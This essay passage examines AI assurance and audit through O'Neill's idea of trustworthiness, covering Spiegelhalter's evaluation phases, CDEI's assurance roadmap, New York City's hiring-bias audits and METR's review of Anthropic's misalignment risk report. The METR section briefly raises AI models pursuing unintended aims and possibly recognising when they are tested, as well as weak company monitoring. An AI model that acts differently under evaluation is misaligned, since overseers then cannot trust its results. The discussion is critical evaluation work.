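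J. Adam Carter objects to Simion and Kelp's account because some systems have functions that are bad for their users. YouTube's recommendation system has the function of keeping people watching, which brings in advertising revenue, and researchers have found that it recommends conspiracy videos disproportionately. If it is extremely good at keeping people watching, it seems to count as maximally trustworthy on Simion and Kelp's account.

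They could avoid this by considering only functions that involve representing the world accurately, such as identifying tumours or faces. But then most AI would fail to be trustworthy, including both YouTube's recommender and AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes useful computer programs. Carter presents this as a minor objection to a promising account.

O'Neill asks in what matters someone is trustworthy, which suggests a reply that removes the paradox. An advertiser might reasonably rely on the recommender to hold people's attention, while a viewer should not rely on it for accurate information. But this also means that users learn very little from the label "trustworthy AI" unless someone specifies who is relying on the system and for what.

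### Claims by an algorithm and about it

Spiegelhalter takes a more practical approach that doesn't require deciding whether machines can be trustworthy. In his 2018 slides, he starts from O'Neill's advice to demonstrate trustworthiness and asks for trustworthy claims both by an algorithm and about it.

His slides include a claim from GLADYS, a program that interviewed patients with stomach pain and added up the evidence for a peptic ulcer. One patient's answers gave 28 points in favour, including some for smoking and for pain that food relieved, and 12 against. The program subtracted another 8 because only 30% of such patients have an ulcer, leaving a score of 8, which corresponded to a 68% probability. For that figure to be trustworthy, about 68 of every 100 patients who receive it should have an ulcer. A doctor can check this against records and see which answers affected the score.

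Claims about an algorithm come from people, usually the company selling it. In June 2018 the company Babylon published studies of its diagnostic system. Critics in *The Lancet* objected to the selection of cases, the influence of one poorly performing doctor on the results and the lack of statistical testing, but commended the company for doing the studies.

This approach suits O'Neill's account because outsiders can trace a claim to its source and check it. It has to be adapted for systems that act instead of giving answers. A program that edits files on someone's computer may delete a file without first making any claim, so its user depends on the developer's claims about how it will behave.

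### Four phases of evaluation

To check claims about algorithms, Spiegelhalter proposes four phases modelled on drug trials, drawing on a 1994 paper by Stead and colleagues.

| Phase | Drugs | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety tests on the first human subjects | Digital testing on a set of test cases |
| 2 | Estimates of the drug's effect and best use in selected patients | Laboratory testing, including comparison with humans |
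| 3 | Randomised trials against existing treatment | Field testing in controlled trials |
| 4 | Monitoring for long-term side effects | Monitoring for problems in routine use |

Test scores come from the first phase and can mislead even there. Spiegelhalter compared methods for predicting which *Titanic* passengers survived. A simple decision tree and an over-complicated one both classified 80.6% of the test cases correctly, but the complicated one gave less accurate probabilities. He then repeatedly resampled the test cases and estimated only a 63% probability that the simple tree was really the best method.

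Comparing AI systems with experts has its own difficulties. In a 1970s evaluation of Mycin, an early medical program, assessors considered more than 30% of judgements unacceptable, whether they came from the program or from clinicians.

The importance of field testing is clearest in a trial of a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. Over 29 months, researchers randomly assigned 40 junior doctors in accident and emergency departments to four groups:

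- 12 worked as usual.
- 12 filled in forms that required them to give an initial diagnosis.
- 8 used the forms and the computer program.
- 8 used the forms and the program, and also received feedback on their performance.

The researchers randomised doctors rather than individual patients, so that doctors could not apply what they learned from the program to patients in the comparison group.

In the trial, which covered more than 5,000 patients, the program was clumsy to use and only 64% of its diagnoses were accurate. Its diagnoses of appendicitis were right less than half the time, though its diagnoses of "non-specific" pain, meaning pain with no identified cause, were right 82% of the time. Doctors used the computer in only half the cases, and its result arrived in time in only 39%. It very rarely corrected a doctor's wrong initial diagnosis.

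Yet among patients with non-specific pain, hospital admissions and surgery fell by more than 45%. Spiegelhalter's explanation is that junior doctors had become better at recognising such pain themselves. He attributes their improvement to the forms and the computer, which encouraged them to commit to a diagnosis. Since he credits both, the result does not show that the software added anything to the paper forms.

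Someone who looked only at the 64% accuracy would probably have rejected the program and missed its benefit. A hospital could also make the opposite mistake and buy a highly accurate program that its doctors ignore, or one whose results arrive after they have decided. A test score describes how the software performs on a set of cases, but the software's effect in practice also depends on how people use it.

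Even a successful field trial may not persuade the public. In a randomised trial with more than 3,000 people, those told their "heart age" had reduced their risk of heart disease more after a year than those given a standard risk score. Spiegelhalter and others adapted an existing risk model for an online heart age calculator, which 2.9 million people used in three days. Some of his colleagues were furious. The calculator gave nearly everyone a heart age above their real age, and it ignored exercise because the family doctors' records behind the model had no data on fitness. The complaint about exercise was reasonable, and the developers planned to add exercise to the calculator.

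## AI assurance and audit measured against O'Neill's criteria

AI assurance means gathering evidence about whether an AI system or its maker meets stated criteria, evaluating that evidence and telling others the result. Audit is one form of it. The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) set out a plan for an industry of such checking in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021).

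### Justified trust

CDEI separates trust from trustworthiness much as O'Neill does, and calls trust in something that deserves it "justified trust". It calls the two possible errors misplaced trust and unjustified mistrust.

Organisations that want justified trust must solve two problems. The information problem is to find out, reliably and consistently, whether a system is trustworthy. The communication problem is to give the evidence to the people who need it, in a form they can follow, so that they can "direct their trust or distrust accordingly".

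CDEI's model of an assurance engagement comes from accounting and has three parties. The responsible party answers for what is being examined, the practitioner examines it, and the assurance user relies on the practitioner's conclusion. If a hospital buys a program that reads scans, the developer is the responsible party, an outside testing firm may be the practitioner, and the hospital is the user. CDEI thinks a developer's own checks will often be insufficient, because the developer has a business interest in the result.

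The patient whose scan the program reads is not one of the three parties. CDEI wants affected people to understand enough to exercise their rights, but it leaves frontline staff to tell them that the system complies. By then the evidence has passed from the tester to the hospital and then to its staff, so the patient has little chance of tracing the claim to its source. CDEI also warns that companies may offer the public "empty explanations" meant to soothe them.

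CDEI never mentions O'Neill in the roadmap, and the similarity does not show that she influenced it, since Reinhardt took the same distinction from other philosophers. CDEI's aims also differ somewhat from O'Neill's. It has no name for the case in which a system is untrustworthy and people sensibly refuse it, which O'Neill would count as a success. It also wants assurance to speed the adoption of AI and to become a large industry like cyber security, which employed 43,000 people in Britain in 2019.

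The Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) platform, a website with tools and teaching materials for people who assure AI systems, draws on O'Neill. Its guide *Understanding the Assurance Ecosystem* quotes her on the need to "actively check one another's claims" and her warning that this is "pretty hard for many of us". It attributes the difficulty to the information and communication problems CDEI described. The guide also says that "assurance is about building trust", which is the aim O'Neill rejects, but this is probably loose wording rather than disagreement, since the next line turns to trustworthiness. Still, a company that buys assurance to build trust has a reason to choose checks it expects to pass. CDEI found that many assurance services already focused on whatever most affected the client's reputation, and warned of "ethics washing".

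### Binary rules and individual judgement

Some properties of an AI system, such as its accuracy on an agreed set of cases, are fairly easy to standardise, but its effects on society are not. CDEI argues that "individual judgement will always be required" to decide which effects matter, how much harm is acceptable and who must reduce it. CDEI hopes for common methods of measuring bias but doubts that people will ever agree on one acceptable level for every use.

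One scheme CDEI describes, from the US-led non-profit ForHumanity, leaves as little as possible to judgement. ForHumanity writes rules for auditing AI systems on bias, privacy, ethics, trust and cybersecurity. Each rule must be measurable, unambiguous and binary, so that a system either complies or does not. The rules must also be practicable, rest on consensus, and be open source and subject to revision.

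ForHumanity's audit rules are binary. A rule requiring a company to test its hiring software for bias every year would qualify, because two auditors who look at the dated test reports will agree on whether the company complied. They may well disagree about a rule requiring the software to be fair, which would not qualify until somebody specified what fairness consists of. Binary rules let readers compare companies, allow many more auditors to do the work, and make it harder for a company to sway a friendly auditor. But they give the auditor no reason to ask whether the annual test covered the applicants most likely to suffer. A system can also pass every rule and still be unsuitable for its job. CDEI points out that testing can show only whether a system meets its requirements, and that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements.

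Relying on judgement also has drawbacks. CDEI observes that AI audits without agreed standards are closer to advice, because so much depends on the auditor's opinion, and that a certificate based on opinion alone can give false confidence. It proposes measuring what can be measured and using informed judgement for the rest. That seems right, though someone still has to decide which questions to measure and which to leave to judgement, and companies will usually prefer questions with a pass mark.

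The case for standard evidence has become stronger as companies have started to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that periodic audits cannot keep up with them. An agent may exist only briefly and may behave differently each time, and there are too few auditors to review every one. Lupo and colleagues propose continuous checking, which companies already use in cybersecurity. It works roughly as follows:

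1. The organisation turns a legal requirement into a specific claim about its system.
2. It identifies the risks to that claim and the controls that should prevent them.
3. Software repeatedly collects evidence on whether each control works, and records success or failure.
4. The software combines these results into a verdict on the claim, then on the system, the organisation and a wider group of organisations.
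5. Auditors examine the evidence, and their findings go back to the managers.

To show how this would work, they mapped the Australian government's AI guardrails onto Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work.

Parts of this approach fit O'Neill's account well. Each claim can be traced to specific evidence, and when a control fails, the failure counts against the claim that depended on it. Continuous checking also reduces the problem of institutions behaving well only while inspectors are present. An hourly test is better than an expert's annual visit for questions such as whether an assistant can open files that its user has no permission to see.

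Combining the results into a single verdict on an organisation may hide as much as the hospital stars did, since a reader who sees only the verdict cannot tell a trivial failure from a dangerous one. Readers with access to the lower levels could tell the difference, but an organisation might publish only the top one. Lupo and colleagues have also not shown that TAIP makes systems safer. They built a benchmark from their own model of assurance, scored thirteen existing frameworks on it, and then rated their own framework "posture-ready", which shows only that TAIP has the features they were looking for.

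### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have them independently audited every year against a standard measure of race and sex bias, to publish the results, and to notify applicants. Applying O'Neill's criteria to this law extends her argument rather than reporting her view.

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool accepts 200 of 1,000 men (20%) and 80 of 500 women (16%), the impact ratio for women is 16 ÷ 20, or 0.8. For tools that score applicants, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city sets no minimum, and an employer with a poor result may keep using the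 tool.

The ratio is an imperfect performance indicator in O'Neill's sense. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1 for every group but be useless for finding suitable staff. A tool that rejected nearly all disabled applicants could score just as well, because the audit covers only race and sex. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list further problems with the ratios, the groups included and the reliability of the data. They work for an audit firm, Eticas.ai, and found these problems while writing software to automate the city's audits.

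The city prescribes a formula but, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, leaves auditors to decide how they get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Employers may also exclude data from particular periods if they disclose it. Two audits can therefore apply the same formula to data that aren't comparable. The city loses much of the consistency that a standard measure should bring, and does not gain the considered judgement that O'Neill wanted instead.

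Most employers published none of the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, who found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, an applicant who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

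Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues did find reported ratios above 0.8. An employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law does not apply to it, so the published results may be better than the unpublished ones. This is a perverse incentive of the kind O'Neill described, except that the employer can withhold the figure instead of improving it. Wright and colleagues concluded that the law was of little use to job seekers. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, told SHRM, an association for human resources staff, that the law was "absolutely toothless".

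Good enforcement would have removed some of this uncertainty, but in a December 2025 audit the New York State Comptroller called the responsible city department's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the faults included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of whether employers had complied.

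Accountability should improve conduct and inform outsiders, and Local Law 144 has so far done little of either. Its record is weak evidence against standard measures in general, because the Welsh study found benefits from tables that covered every school, whereas New York's employers can mostly choose whether to be included. The city could require every employer that uses an automated tool to register it, and to give a reason if it claims an exemption. Applicants would then know what a missing audit meant, even if the ratio remained a crude measure.

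### An expert review of catastrophic risk

METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, works very differently. In October 2026 it reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. That part covered misalignment, which means AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend. O'Neill's criteria were not part of the review, and this report applies them to it, as it did to the hiring law.

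Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument on misalignment into eight numbered claims, including "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". It also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise when they are being tested more often than the company believes. An outsider can question claims this specific, so the report is a better starting point than a general assurance that the models are safe.

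*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's assessment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

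The company would have passed a binary test of whether it had assessed the risk and found it low. The reviewers could add that this conclusion was probably correct, but for a reason that may not hold once models become more capable. A score could not have conveyed that qualification, which comes close to the "substantive and knowledgeable" judgement O'Neill asked for.

The review fell short of her standard in other ways. Jurkovic and colleagues, who describe their review as "relatively lightweight", worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not inspect the evidence behind it. Anthropic also had the power to veto or redact the review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments and left its conclusions unchanged. But that power can make reviewers cautious even when it isn't used.

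Expert review of this kind probably serves the first purpose of accountability, improving conduct, better than the second. A company whose confidential evidence is weak now has to expect informed critics to say so in public. Outsiders also learned that the monitoring was worse than it looked, which they could not have found out from the redacted report. But they cannot examine the withheld examples to decide whether METR read them correctly, so they have to take METR's word for it.

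This dependence grew when METR gained better access. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations, so other experts could have helped interpret it.

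The disagreements were significant. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A table of redactions is much better than silence because it shows readers where they are relying on METR's judgement, but it does not let them check that judgement.

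Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, had argued for a more demanding standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She accepts that other scientists must generally trust evaluators not to lie, but she argues that they should not also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Evaluators should therefore publish as much of their evidence as they can. This would permit "evaluation of the evaluators" and make it harder for companies to get away with choosing friendly ones. Cotra grants that redactions and limited staff prevent complete transparency.

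Most people could no more use such evidence than a patient in Hamburg could use the *E. coli* genome. They would still benefit indirectly, because a reviewer whose work other scientists can check has more reason to be careful. Cotra also thinks that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify cleanly, and that the science is too young for settled standards. If so, a checklist for this kind of risk would be premature, and investigators should focus on producing better evidence.

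### Who assures the assurers?

Relying on expert judgement requires trusting the experts, and some critics think trust in METR is misplaced. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access, and compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of sometimes placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR had too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. Gyges quoted METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges noted that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

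METR's review appeared a month later, and its criticisms show that these ties did not prevent METR from publishing unwelcome findings. The criticisms do not show what a more distant reviewer would have found. Disclosing the ties gave readers some of the information they need to assess METR. But METR still lacks the authority of a bank regulator, which the bank cannot dismiss, because METR depends on the company for access.

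Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* proposes treating assurers more like members of an established profession. The non-profit, which brings together companies, academics and campaigners, wants policymakers to prioritise a skills framework and professional standards. Overseeing bodies would regularly assess assurers' competence, keep public registers, hear complaints and whistleblowers, and publish the outcome of disciplinary cases, and could strike off members who broke the rules. The British government has moved in the same direction. In 2021 CDEI called for accreditation bodies to "check the checkers", and the government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025 set out plans for a code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession.

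Laypeople may be unable to judge an assessment of misalignment, but they can easily check a register to see whether the assessor is qualified and whether anyone has upheld a complaint against them. O'Neill's computer shopper relies on a brand and a guarantee in the same way. But how reliable registration is as a sign depends on how well assessors are disciplined. Harold Shipman was a registered doctor, and the credit rating agencies that gave top grades to bad mortgage investments before 2008 were well-established firms. A register also doesn't change who chooses and pays the assurer, which is the most likely source of a lenient judgement.

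The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois will be the first American state to require large developers of the most advanced AI to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Those developers can decline a review by METR, but they will not be able to decline these audits. If the auditors check only whether a developer has followed its own safety plan, a developer with a weak plan can pass every year. The public will learn little unless the auditors may also judge the plan and publish their reasons.
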